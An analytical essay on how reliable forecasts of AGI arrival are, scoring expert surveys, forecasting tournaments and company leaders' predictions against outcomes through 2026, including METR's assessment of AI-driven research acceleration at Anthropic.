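Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, take a harder line. Their argument is about the chance that AI causes human extinction, but people often apply it to AGI dates as well. It runs roughly as follows:

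1. A government that imposes costs on people because of a probability must be able to justify that probability to them.
2. A forecaster can justify a probability with past cases, with a theory, or with a good personal record.
3. AI extinction has no past cases that are similar enough.
4. There is no theory of it comparable to the physics of asteroid impacts.
5. A good record on other questions doesn't show skill on this one.
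6. So governments shouldn't base policy on these probabilities.

The argument is weaker for dates than for extinction. Past cases are scarce for both, but AI progress, unlike extinction, can be measured along the way. The fifth premise also relies partly on the difficulty of scoring very small probabilities. In the supporting example, one forecaster knows every true probability, and another also knows them but never gives a forecast below 1%. Telling them apart by a common scoring rule would take about a trillion forecasts if they forecast different events. If they forecast the same events, about 100,000 would be enough, or fewer than 1,000 if all the events were unlikely. In any case, a 10% or 50% chance of AGI by some year is not a very small probability.

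Katja Grace answers Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion by arguing that governments have to act on some guess anyway. But in AI Impacts' FAQ she also accepts that trustworthy models are better where they exist, and says the survey's forecasts should often prompt urgent analysis rather than action on the exact numbers. So she agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that the numbers are rough, but disagrees with them about whether a rough number is better than none when a government has to decide.

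Whether an unreliable forecast is useful depends on the decision. Suppose a precaution costs $1 billion and prevents $10 billion of harm if AGI arrives by 2035, but does nothing otherwise. It is worth buying if the chance of AGI by then is above 10%. Forecasts of 20% and 60% are far apart, but both justify the precaution. If it cost $4 billion, the threshold would be 40%, and only the 60% forecast would justify it. Unreliable forecasts can therefore support cheap precautions much more easily than expensive ones. This doesn't fully answer the first premise, because the people paying may still want to know where the 20% came from.

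We can also rank forecasts without thinking any of them reliable. If one forecaster has underestimated AI progress every year and another has been roughly right, I would give the second more weight on AGI, even though both could be off by decades. Narayanan and Kapoor object that a good record at predicting elections would not make someone believable about aliens landing. But next year's benchmark scores and the date of AGI share causes, such as investment and the pace of research. A good record on the scores should therefore count for something, though it can't show that a forecaster knows how high the scores must go before AI can do most people's work.

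### Whether a detailed model does better

Some forecasters hope to avoid these problems by building a detailed model of AI progress instead of relying on judgment. There is good evidence for models in other fields. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared professionals' predictions with simple statistical formulas, and the formulas did better almost every time. A later study built a formula for each of 29 clinicians from their past diagnoses. Kahneman and Klein report that the formula almost always beat the clinician it imitated, apparently because it was consistent, while people judge the same case differently on different days.

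Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, claim that models are also better than expert judgment in AI. Their evidence is five case studies of famous predictions, which is thin support for a general rule. Researchers could check Meehl's formulas against hundreds of people whose outcomes were known, but there are no past arrivals of AGI to use in fitting or checking a model that forecasts when it will arrive.

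A simple model shows where judgment gets back in. Say AGI arrives once the length of task that AI can complete has doubled *N* more times, and each doubling takes *d* months:

months until AGI = *N* × *d*.

If the length of task AI can complete must double *N* = 8 more times to reach AGI, and each doubling takes *d* = 6 months, AGI is 4 years away. If *N* could be anything from 6 to 16 and *d* anything from 4 to 12, the wait is between 2 and 16 years. Data can narrow the range for *d*, at least while the trend holds. *N* depends on what length of task amounts to AGI, and whether task length is even the right measure, and we have no reason to expect anyone to be expert on those questions. Adding more parts to the model may help, but some of them will be guesses like *N*.

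Actual extrapolations have been unstable too. Before 2015 the economist Robin Hanson informally asked AI researchers how far their subfields had come in twenty years. Most said 5% or 10% of the way to human level, which at a steady pace implies centuries. Grace (2015) points out in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?* that surveys asking directly for a date gave thirty or forty years. One explanation she offers is that people underestimate how long their own projects will take, in which case Hanson's method should have been more accurate. But a similar calculation in the 2023 ESPAI gave a median of 19 years. The samples and questions differed, so the comparison is imperfect, but it gives little reason to prefer the extrapolation to the direct answer.

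People who build detailed models also change their minds a great deal. In 2018 Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, had a median of 2070 for AGI, according to the project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. In November 2026 his team's forecast centred on about 2028. This four-decade shift may have been the right response to the evidence, but at least one of the two dates is far off.

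A fair test would be to ask model-builders and good general forecasters the same questions, with outcomes that will be known in a year or two, and score both groups. If the model-builders scored better, we would have reason to trust their estimate of *d*, but their estimate of *N* would still be untested.

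## How forecasts made since 2016 have turned out

Nobody can score a forecast of AGI until AGI arrives, but many of the people who made such forecasts also predicted nearer events. ESPAI respondents estimated when AI would be able to do dozens of narrower tasks, and other groups have forecast AI's scores on particular tests. AI has mostly progressed faster than these forecasters expected in language, code and, above all, mathematics, while robotics has progressed more slowly.

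### Eleven tasks from the ESPAI surveys

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, reported the first round and noted that many of its tasks had forecast dates within ten years, so the respondents' accuracy could eventually be checked. Those ten years are now over. The table covers eleven tasks from the four rounds. "Too late" means that AI could do the task before the forecast year, and "too early" means that the forecast year passed before AI could do it.

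| Task | Median year, by survey round | Position in December 2026 | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write simple Python code from a specification and examples | 2016: 2024; 2022: about 2027; 2023: 2025 | Reached in 2023 or early 2024 | Too late |
| Write a high-school history essay that gets high grades | 2016: 2026 | Reached by 2023 | Too late |
| Fine-tune an open language model unaided | 2023: by 2028 | Reached by the end of 2025 | Too late |
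| Build a website that processes payments | 2023: by 2028 | Almost certainly reached | Too late |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2016: 2050; 2023: by 2033 | Almost certainly reached | Too late |
| Routinely think up and prove theorems fit for top journals | 2016: 2059; 2023: 2045 | Probably reached | Probably too late |
| Solve a long-standing problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | 2023: 2050; 2024: about 2054 | Almost certainly reached by October 2026 | Too late |
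| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 2016: 2022; 2023: by 2033 | Missed the 2016 date; unclear now | Too early (2016) |
| Do a truck driver's job | 2016: 2027; 2023: later than in 2016 | Not reached | Pending |
| Wire a new house | 2023: after 2033 | Not reached | Pending |
| Do a surgeon's job | 2016: 2053; 2023: later than in 2016 | Not reached | Pending |

Some of the 2023 entries give only the latest year the median could be. Grace and colleagues report that 33 of the 39 tasks had at least even odds of becoming feasible within ten years, so a median marked "by 2033" may be several years earlier. The 2023 dates for theorems and Millennium-type problems come from waits of 22 and 27 years listed in VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. The 2022 and 2023 dates for Python come from 80,000 Hours' review, which says AI could perhaps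 do the task in 2023 and definitely by 2024.

Several verdicts are judgments because nobody has run the exact test. The payment site task counts as reached because AI could complete three-hour software tasks fairly reliably in spring 2026, and a task is feasible under the survey's definition if a leading laboratory could manage it within a year. The evidence for fine-tuning is RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning problems that includes fine-tuning a small language model. Epoch AI reports that the best AI score at the end of 2025 was 1.13, where 1 is human expert level. Putnam competition problems have known answers, so they should be easier than the open problems AI has since solved. The verdict on the theorem task is less certain because AI must also choose what to prove.

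### Why the simple tally misleads

Seven of the eleven forecasts were too late or probably too late, one was too early, and three are pending. Even perfectly calibrated forecasters would appear to underestimate the pace of progress in a count like this, so the seven-to-one split is weaker evidence of such a bias than it seems. If their median year for a task is 2045, the forecast can be shown to be too late as soon as AI does the task, but it can't be shown to be too early until 2045 has passed.

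Suppose a perfectly calibrated group made twenty forecasts in 2016. Ten tasks had a median year of 2022. The other ten had a median year of 2045 and a 20% chance of happening by the end of 2026. On average, this is how they would stand now:

| | Too late | Too early | Pending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten tasks with a median year of 2022 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Ten tasks with a median year of 2045 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
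| All twenty | 7 | 5 | 8 |

The group seems to lean towards "too slow" by seven to five, although it made no systematic error. Adding more distant tasks would make the split more lopsided.

The simplest correction is to count only forecasts whose median year has passed. In the example, this gives five to five, as it should. In the table of real tasks, it leaves only the 2016 forecasts for Python, the history essay and laundry. Two of these were too late and one was too early, so a score of seven to one becomes two to one. Three forecasts picked to cover different kinds of task can't show a general bias in either direction.

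This correction also excludes the mathematics forecasts, which were the least accurate. A second method keeps them by adding up the probabilities that respondents gave to each task happening by now and comparing the total with the number of tasks that have happened. In the example, the ten distant tasks have a 20% chance each, so about two should have happened. If six had, the forecasts would have been too slow, even though the median forecast year for these tasks is still 19 years away.

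The 2016 round is the best place to apply the first correction, because 20 of its 32 tasks had median dates within ten years. Levermore (2023) scored the round when fewer of those dates had passed, and found that AI had progressed faster than forecast in text generation and coding, and more slowly in games and robotics. Some of the respondents' shortest forecasts were for games and robotics, including three years for beating the best Angry Birds players and less than six for folding laundry.

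Levermore's fuller write-up, *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, gives the median forecasts a Brier score of 0.21. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0 and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, so the researchers did only slightly better than a person who knew nothing. But their forecasts had no strong overall lean towards "too slow" or "too fast", at least up to early 2023. Multiplying every predicted wait by 1.5 would have worsened the score to 0.26, and dividing every wait by 1.5 would have worsened it to 0.29.

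### The tasks that researchers moved later

Grace and colleagues compared researchers' 2016 forecasts for 18 tasks with those in later surveys and found that the predicted dates had moved later for 15 tasks and earlier for three. Judging by the published medians, the three were the Putnam competition, publishable theorems and a bestselling novel. The 2016 respondents had expected all three to take more than thirty years.

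Among the other 15 tasks, the 2016 forecast was too early for laundry but close for the Python task, which researchers expected AI to do in 2024. New forecasts can also move in the wrong direction. In 2022, a year or two before AI could do the Python task, respondents moved the date to about 2027, a worse forecast even though they had six more years of history to draw on.

In *Through a glass darkly*, Alexander (2023) found that the 2016 survey seemed accurate but the 2022 repeat was unreliable, because its respondents often misjudged milestones that AI had already reached. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* pointed out that the 2022 respondents put some tasks five years away that ChatGPT could do within months. The commenter argued that the good result in 2016 was probably luck, unless the newer experts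 were worse than the old ones.

Luck may explain part of this, but the survey's design may also have contributed. The software assigned tasks at random, so a specialist in computer vision might have had to forecast when AI would write code. AI Impacts collected around 250 estimates for each task in 2023, and most can't have come from people who followed that task closely. The questions also asked about future years, which may have led some respondents to assume that AI couldn't yet do anything on the list. Both problems remain when the same people forecast HLMI, which covers everyone's specialty at once.

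Forecast dates began to move earlier after ChatGPT was released. Forecasts for the 32 tasks in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys moved one year earlier on average, with 21 moving earlier and 11 later.

### Mathematics

In September 2026, AI seems to have solved the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, although the result still awaits formal validation. ESPAI's question also accepts other long-standing problems, and AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October. Less than two years earlier, in December 2024, the median ESPAI forecast for a problem of this kind had been about 2054, according to Todd. The 2023 median was 2050, so researchers seem to have moved the date about four years later just before the event. (A change in how AI Impacts combined the answers could account for some of that.)

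A rough calculation from researchers' forecasts gives AI about a 1% chance of solving such a problem by September 2026. It uses the gamma curve that fits the typical HLMI answers, with *k* = 1.5, stretched to reach 50% in 2054. Averaging many individual curves would give a somewhat higher chance, because a few respondents expected a solution soon, but it would still be low.

LEAP's experts came closer. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. The experts disagreed widely. The most confident quarter gave 81% and the least confident quarter 30%, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2025). Their question was easier than ESPAI's, since help counted as well as a full solution, and it was asked later, when AI was already better at mathematics. The two groups may therefore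 have differed less than their answers suggest.

Todd, who expected faster progress than most of the panel, gave only a 7% chance of a solution by December 2027. He had expected a larger gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that need a new idea. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was almost the only person he found who had predicted the breakthrough.

ESPAI respondents also got the order of events wrong, expecting AI to write a bestselling novel about twenty years before it achieved these feats of mathematics. They may have ranked tasks by how hard people find them. A computer can check a proof, so an AI can practise on millions of mathematics problems without a human judge, which it can't do with fiction. A forecaster who overlooked this would have predicted too late a date for mathematics even if they judged the general pace of AI progress well.

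### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was a more careful test of forecasting skill. In 2022 it brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons and disease, who answered 172 questions about threats to humanity and tried to change each other's minds. By the time of the accuracy review, 38 of the questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened in AI:

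| Test | What it measures | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition problems at school level | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions from dozens of academic subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | Understanding of long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | Gold-medal performance by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | | 24.6% | 9.7% |

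Both groups underestimated how well AI would do on the four tests, and the superforecasters were further off. The four errors are not independent, because the same few language models produced most of the gains on all four tests. Anyone who underestimated those models would have been wrong every time.

The experts' lead on AI may also reflect optimism more than knowledge. Participants overestimated progress in climate technology, and the experts' forecasts were further off than the superforecasters'. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, the superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. The experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the actual total was 0.01 million. The experts predicted faster progress than the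 superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate only about AI.

Across all the settled questions, superforecasters and experts in the relevant field were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still didn't beat the trend rule. The rules had an advantage because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Even so, a panel's forecast of an AI benchmark should probably include a simple trend extrapolation for comparison.

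It is too early to score the tournament's AGI forecasts. Superforecasters gave a 50% chance of "advanced AI" by 2060, according to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* But in a later questionnaire they gave a 13% chance that AGI able to fully replace human labour, or to transform the world as deeply, would exist by 2070. They also gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by 2030 that AGI exists, while the experts gave 9%. That question will be settled within about four years, but the answer will depend on one person's judgment.

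### LEAP and other forecasts of test scores

The target dates for many of LEAP's forecasts haven't arrived yet, but there have already been surprises on two of its measures. FrontierMath is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check, and the score is the percentage that an AI solves. METR's time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, at which AI succeeds 80% of the time. A time horizon of three hours doesn't mean that the AI works for three hours, or that it can do three hours of any other kind of work.

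The table compares LEAP forecasts with those from a separate survey that Epoch AI analysed. That survey's 421 participants came mostly through social media and an AI newsletter, and half of them expected HLMI by 2030.

| Measure and target date | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 421 survey participants | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software faults), end of 2025 | 421 survey participants | 88% | 80.9% |
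| Cybench (computer-security contests), end of 2025 | 421 survey participants | 62% | 82% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd, on the LEAP panel | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming), end of 2026 | Todd, on the LEAP panel | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | LEAP experts | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro were higher than those of most LEAP panelists, so the typical panelist missed by even more. The enthusiasts in the other survey had expected FrontierMath scores to reach 40% a year before the date for which Todd predicted 32%. They were almost exactly right, which shows that the rapid progress of 2025 was possible to foresee.

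The time-horizon forecast went out of date almost at once. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the best published figure was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, so most of the growth that panelists expected over eight months had already happened. The forecasts can't be scored until the end of the year, but Todd's forecast of six hours looked on track in October.

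The Forecasting Research Institute also asked when the horizon would reach eight hours. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. The experts' forecast of growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by December implies about 1.2 doublings in eight months, or one every seven months. Going from 3.4 to 8 hours would take another 1.2 doublings, but they allowed at least three years for it. Either the experts expected progress to slow to less than a third of its pace right after 2026, or they didn't compare their two answers. This calculation combines separate medians, so it may not describe any one panelist, but it suggests that forecasters can follow a trend for a few months and then rely on a vague sense that eight hours is a long way off.

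### Todd's comparison of forecasters

In October 2026, Todd compared several groups' forecasts with about 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests that readers could have done well by assuming that whatever the leaders promised in six months would take six to eighteen months.

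He also scored his own five formal LEAP forecasts. Three were inside the range he had given, and two predicted much slower progress than occurred. He names two mistakes. In early 2025 he often guessed halfway between the previous year's fast trend and the older, slower one, because it was unclear whether the faster progress would last. He also failed to see that when scores grow by a steady factor, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, so a score of 4% can look like failure shortly before rapid success.

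The comparison covers only a few questions, most of them about mathematics and software, where the same models drove the results. Todd had also argued in 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, so a finding that almost everyone was too cautious suits his argument. But he does publish his own misses, and most of the outcomes he uses are numbers anyone can check.

A single fast period is also a poor test of skill. Todd's ranking from most to least accurate is almost the same as a ranking from most to least optimistic about AI. Rapid progress would produce that order even if nobody had any skill, and slow progress would reverse it. But optimists have sometimes done badly. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* reports that when forecasts in an earlier competition were too optimistic, they were usually far too optimistic. The scenario *AI 2027* also predicted somewhat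 faster progress than occurred. We would need results from at least one slowdown to know whether the optimists of 2025 understood AI better or just happened to be optimistic during a fast period.

Most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now. This shows little skill, because a forecast of no change would also have been right. But the lack of large effects does count against anyone who expected rapid progress on tests to transform the economy immediately.

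Forecasts of AI's other practical effects erred in both directions. Panelists mostly expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but it assisted with 5.7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed $100 billion by July. Participants in Epoch AI's survey, who were unusually optimistic about AI, underestimated company revenue for 2025 by almost half. Yet they overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

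### Whether these errors carry over to AGI dates

The argument for moving AGI dates earlier is that investment, computing power and better training methods raise benchmark scores and also bring AGI closer. In a simple model, AGI is *N* doublings away and each doubling takes *d* months. A forecaster who thinks *N* is 8 and *d* is 8 expects to wait 64 months, but if doublings take 4 months, the wait is only 32. Someone who has underestimated progress on several tests has probably overestimated *d*, and so should expect AGI sooner.

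The opposing argument is that surprises can also raise *N*. When AI masters a test much sooner than expected but still can't do most people's jobs, we learn that the test required less general ability than we thought. If the same forecaster learns that *d* is 4 but *N* is 16, the wait is 64 months again. Many people once assumed that an AI able to solve famous mathematical problems would be able to do almost anything. In the 2023 ESPAI, the forecast date for solving such a problem was three years later than the date for HLMI, even though HLMI by definition includes that ability. AI seems to have solved one in 2026, but it still can't match people at every physical job.

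Those two forecasts show that mechanically correcting one forecast by the error in another can fail badly. The 2023 respondents expected AI to take 27 years to solve a Millennium-type problem, but it seems to have taken about three, a ninth of the time. If their 24-year forecast for HLMI had been wrong by the same factor, HLMI would have arrived in less than three years, in the middle of 2026, but it did not. Part of the error was specific to mathematics, and only the rest is evidence about AGI.

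There is little direct evidence on whether people who forecast well in the short run also make better forecasts of when AGI will arrive. In Epoch AI's survey, people who expected HLMI after 2030 were slightly more accurate than those who expected it sooner, but the difference could be chance. In the 2022 tournament, short-run accuracy did not correlate with people's estimates of long-run risks. Those estimates weren't dates for AGI, so this evidence is only indirect, but it doesn't support adopting the long-run forecasts of the best short-run forecasters.

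On balance, these errors are a reason to expect AGI somewhat sooner than the older surveys did, but we can't infer from them how much sooner. The adjustment should depend on the definition used. LEAP's definition of AGI covers only non-physical work, where AI has repeatedly surprised forecasters. HLMI and FAOL also require robots, which have missed at least some of the dates forecast in 2016, so success in mathematics should change those forecasts less.

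Forecasters have changed their views only modestly in response to the surprises. In 2025 and again in spring 2026, LEAP asked participants to rate AI's impact by 2040 on forecaster Nate Silver's ten-point scale, where 7 is a technology of the decade, like credit cards, and 8 is one of the century, like electricity. Among people who answered both times, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one point of their earlier answer.

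LEAP's panelists answered in spring 2026, so their 2050 date may already reflect the benchmark results of 2025. Adjusting that date for past errors could therefore count the same surprise twice. The panelists could not, however, have taken account of the mathematical problems that AI solved in autumn 2026.

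## What statements from inside AI companies are worth

Company leaders did well in Todd's comparison of recent forecasts, with dates only slightly too early. They may have known something outsiders didn't, or they may always predict fast progress, and AI happened to progress fast.

Someone who has tested an unreleased model has information that the public lacks. If they also own shares in the company, they have a financial stake in what investors believe. Having inside information doesn't make them skilled at forecasting, which takes practice and feedback. Running an AI company provides little of either on questions like when AGI will arrive.

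### What insiders can see

The best evidence about inside information comes from outsiders who got access to it. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked inside Anthropic to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

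The main measure was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judged that the pace of progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled, but a speedup of about 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised the team.

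The estimate also depends on the method. Other reasonable analyses gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR suggests that this last figure is lower either because Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later growth, or because its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to 1.8 times the old rate, and if the true speed-up is 1.4, to 1.32 times. The team was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It also found that AI working alone could not yet add much to the parts of training that matter most, though Anthropic's researchers had seen "signs of life". But Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR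 found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up Anthropic's competitors. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and forecasts for future models. METR saw this evidence but still couldn't settle the matter, because much of it had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it all together.

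METR disclosed some limits on its independence. One team member declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledged that it might lose access in future if it criticised redactions.

A company's public statements can differ from its private estimates. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares that report with the private version, which METR read. Privately, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

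The difference mattered because a doubling is the threshold in Anthropic's safety policy for dramatic acceleration due to AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the company's models of 15 July had plausibly crossed it already. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. "Not yet 2" was an accurate description of 1.97, but it gave readers the wrong impression. In this case the public statement was more cautious than the private one.

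### How much staff can tell from their own work

Insiders' impressions of their own productivity are much weaker evidence than internal data. In an early 2025 trial, METR found that experienced programmers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI, though they believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. By February 2026, METR thought that AI probably sped programmers up, but considered its new data very weak evidence of how much. In May, METR judged that Anthropic's internal staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its sample size and framing.

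AI can also make a person faster without making them much more useful. The same month, METR explained that AI makes some tasks so quick that people do them even though they weren't worth doing before. If an engineer produces ten extra charts in an hour and nobody needs them, the engineer's speed has risen far more than the value of the work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. METR estimated that the pace of progress, over a different period, had about doubled.

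These figures may still be compatible. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, tries to work backwards from a doubling of progress to the speed-up in researchers' work. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. The argument has three steps:

1. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more computing power. If only the algorithms improve faster, they have to improve more than twice as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra allows a range of 2 to 3 times.
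2. Better algorithms need both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, and the supply of computing power doesn't change, doubling the rate of discovery takes four times the labour. The range becomes 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so today's speed-up has to be larger still, perhaps 10 times.

Staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times. The agreement is interesting, but the result depends heavily on the figure used for the speed-up in overall progress. Suppose algorithms used to supply half of all progress. Doubling the overall rate then requires algorithms to improve three times as fast, which takes nine times the labour. If overall progress is only 1.3 times as fast, algorithms need to improve 1.6 times as fast, which takes about 2.6 times the labour.

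People also disagree about smaller claims. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers what it would mean if Anthropic's Mythos model had quadrupled productivity. On a straightforward reading, the company would be equally happy with no AI at all if its technical staff could do everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. The post describes a gain that large as very unlikely.

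### How long a private lead lasts

Suppose an insider sees each model six months before the public does. They have already seen half of the progress that an outsider must guess at in a one-year forecast, but only a twentieth of it in a ten-year forecast. If progress comes in independent surprises of similar size, uncertainty grows with the square root of the time left, and the advantage fades quickly:

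| Length of forecast | Share already visible to the insider | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 50% | 29% |
| 2 years | 25% | 13% |
| 5 years | 10% | 5% |
| 10 years | 5% | 2.5% |

Knowing the pace of progress is useful for longer than knowing what the next model can do. If AGI is ten years away at the old pace, a lasting doubling of that pace brings it to five years, a 1.3-fold speed-up to about eight, and a threefold speed-up to just over three. But the ten-year figure is a guess about how much work remains, which internal benchmark data can't measure. METR calls the link between its figures and broader real-world ability uncertain.

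Some private news also becomes public quickly. METR's team finished its work at Anthropic on 29 October and published its conclusion on 5 November, though most of the evidence remained secret. By 10 November, the AI Futures Project had shortened its forecasts in response.

Insiders should have the greatest advantage when they make short-term forecasts of something their company measures every day. In December 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told Fortune that Anthropic's revenue passing OpenAI's within a year was "maybe even the most likely world". Fortune puts Anthropic's annualised revenue at $47 billion in May 2026, and Todd puts it at about $65 billion in September. If it grew steadily between those months, it was about $56 billion in July, when the two companies' combined revenue had reached $100 billion. That leaves about $44 billion for OpenAI, so on this rough estimate Amodei's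 prediction came true several months early.

### Dated predictions and what happened

Forecasts of AI's abilities are harder to judge, because so much depends on a few words. Here are some of the best-known ones:

| Who and when | Wording | Deadline | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, March 2025 | "three to six months" until AI is "writing 90 percent of the code" | September 2025 | Missed for code in general; late, or close, at Anthropic |
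| Amodei, October 2024 | Powerful AI "could come as early as 2026" | None | Can't fail |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027" | Early 2027 | Pending |
| Sam Altman, January 2025 | "in 2025, we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" | End of 2025 | Depends on the reading |
| Altman, October 2025 | A goal of "an automated AI research intern by September of 2026" | September 2026 | No agreed test |
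| Elon Musk, March 2024 | "AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year" | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Demis Hassabis, August 2025 | AGI "maybe in the next five to 10 years" | 2030–2035 | Pending |

Amodei made the 90% prediction at the Council on Foreign Relations without specifying whose code he meant. If he meant all the code in the world, he was wrong. In October 2025 he said the prediction had come true within Anthropic and at some of the companies it worked with. But Anthropic later gave a lower figure. According to 智东西's *即将IPO的大模型巨头，劝你暂停AI研究* (2026), a Chinese report on *When AI builds itself*, Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase as of May 2026, up from single digits before February 2025.

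He predicted that the share would reach 90% within six months. If it was still below 90% in May, fourteen months later, the forecast was late even for his own company, and the wait was at least 2.3 times the longest he had allowed for. But anyone who took the forecast as a sign that AI would soon write most of Anthropic's code was closer to the truth than someone who dismissed it.

A missed deadline shows only that the event didn't happen in time. If the event follows soon afterwards, the forecaster understood roughly where AI was going but misjudged the speed. The forecaster may have misunderstood the problem if there is still no sign of the event years later. Dividing the actual wait by the predicted wait distinguishes these cases. Todd's rule of thumb, that six months meant six to eighteen months, allows for a ratio between 1 and 3.

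Altman's statement about agents contains the word "may", so strictly speaking no outcome could refute it. Programmers were already using coding agents in 2025, so the first half of the statement was roughly right. His expectation that agents would also "materially change the output of companies" is harder to defend for that year. By 2026 Anthropic's engineers were shipping far more code, so the change seems to have come late rather than not at all, at least for software companies.

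Altman's research intern was a company goal, and he warned that OpenAI might "totally fail" to reach it. He did not say what the intern would have to do. A human intern might run experiments that someone else designed, or spend three months on a question of their own. In September 2026, *AI is now building its own successor* (Barrett, 2026) reported disclosures from two leading labs that AI was increasingly building the next version of itself. The goal may well have been met by then under a loose definition, but nobody outside OpenAI can judge whether it was met without supplying the definition Altman left out.

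Musk's prediction also lacked a definition, but he was wrong on any ordinary reading, because in 2025 AI still failed at many things that people find easy. He has been moving the date for years. In 2020 he expected AI to be vastly smarter than people within five years. In April 2024, a month after the statement in the table, he said AI would probably outdo the smartest person "next year, within two years". In January 2026 he suggested the end of that year, or 2027 at the latest. That date is one or two years later than the one he gave in 2020, though the wait he predicts has fallen from five years to one or two.

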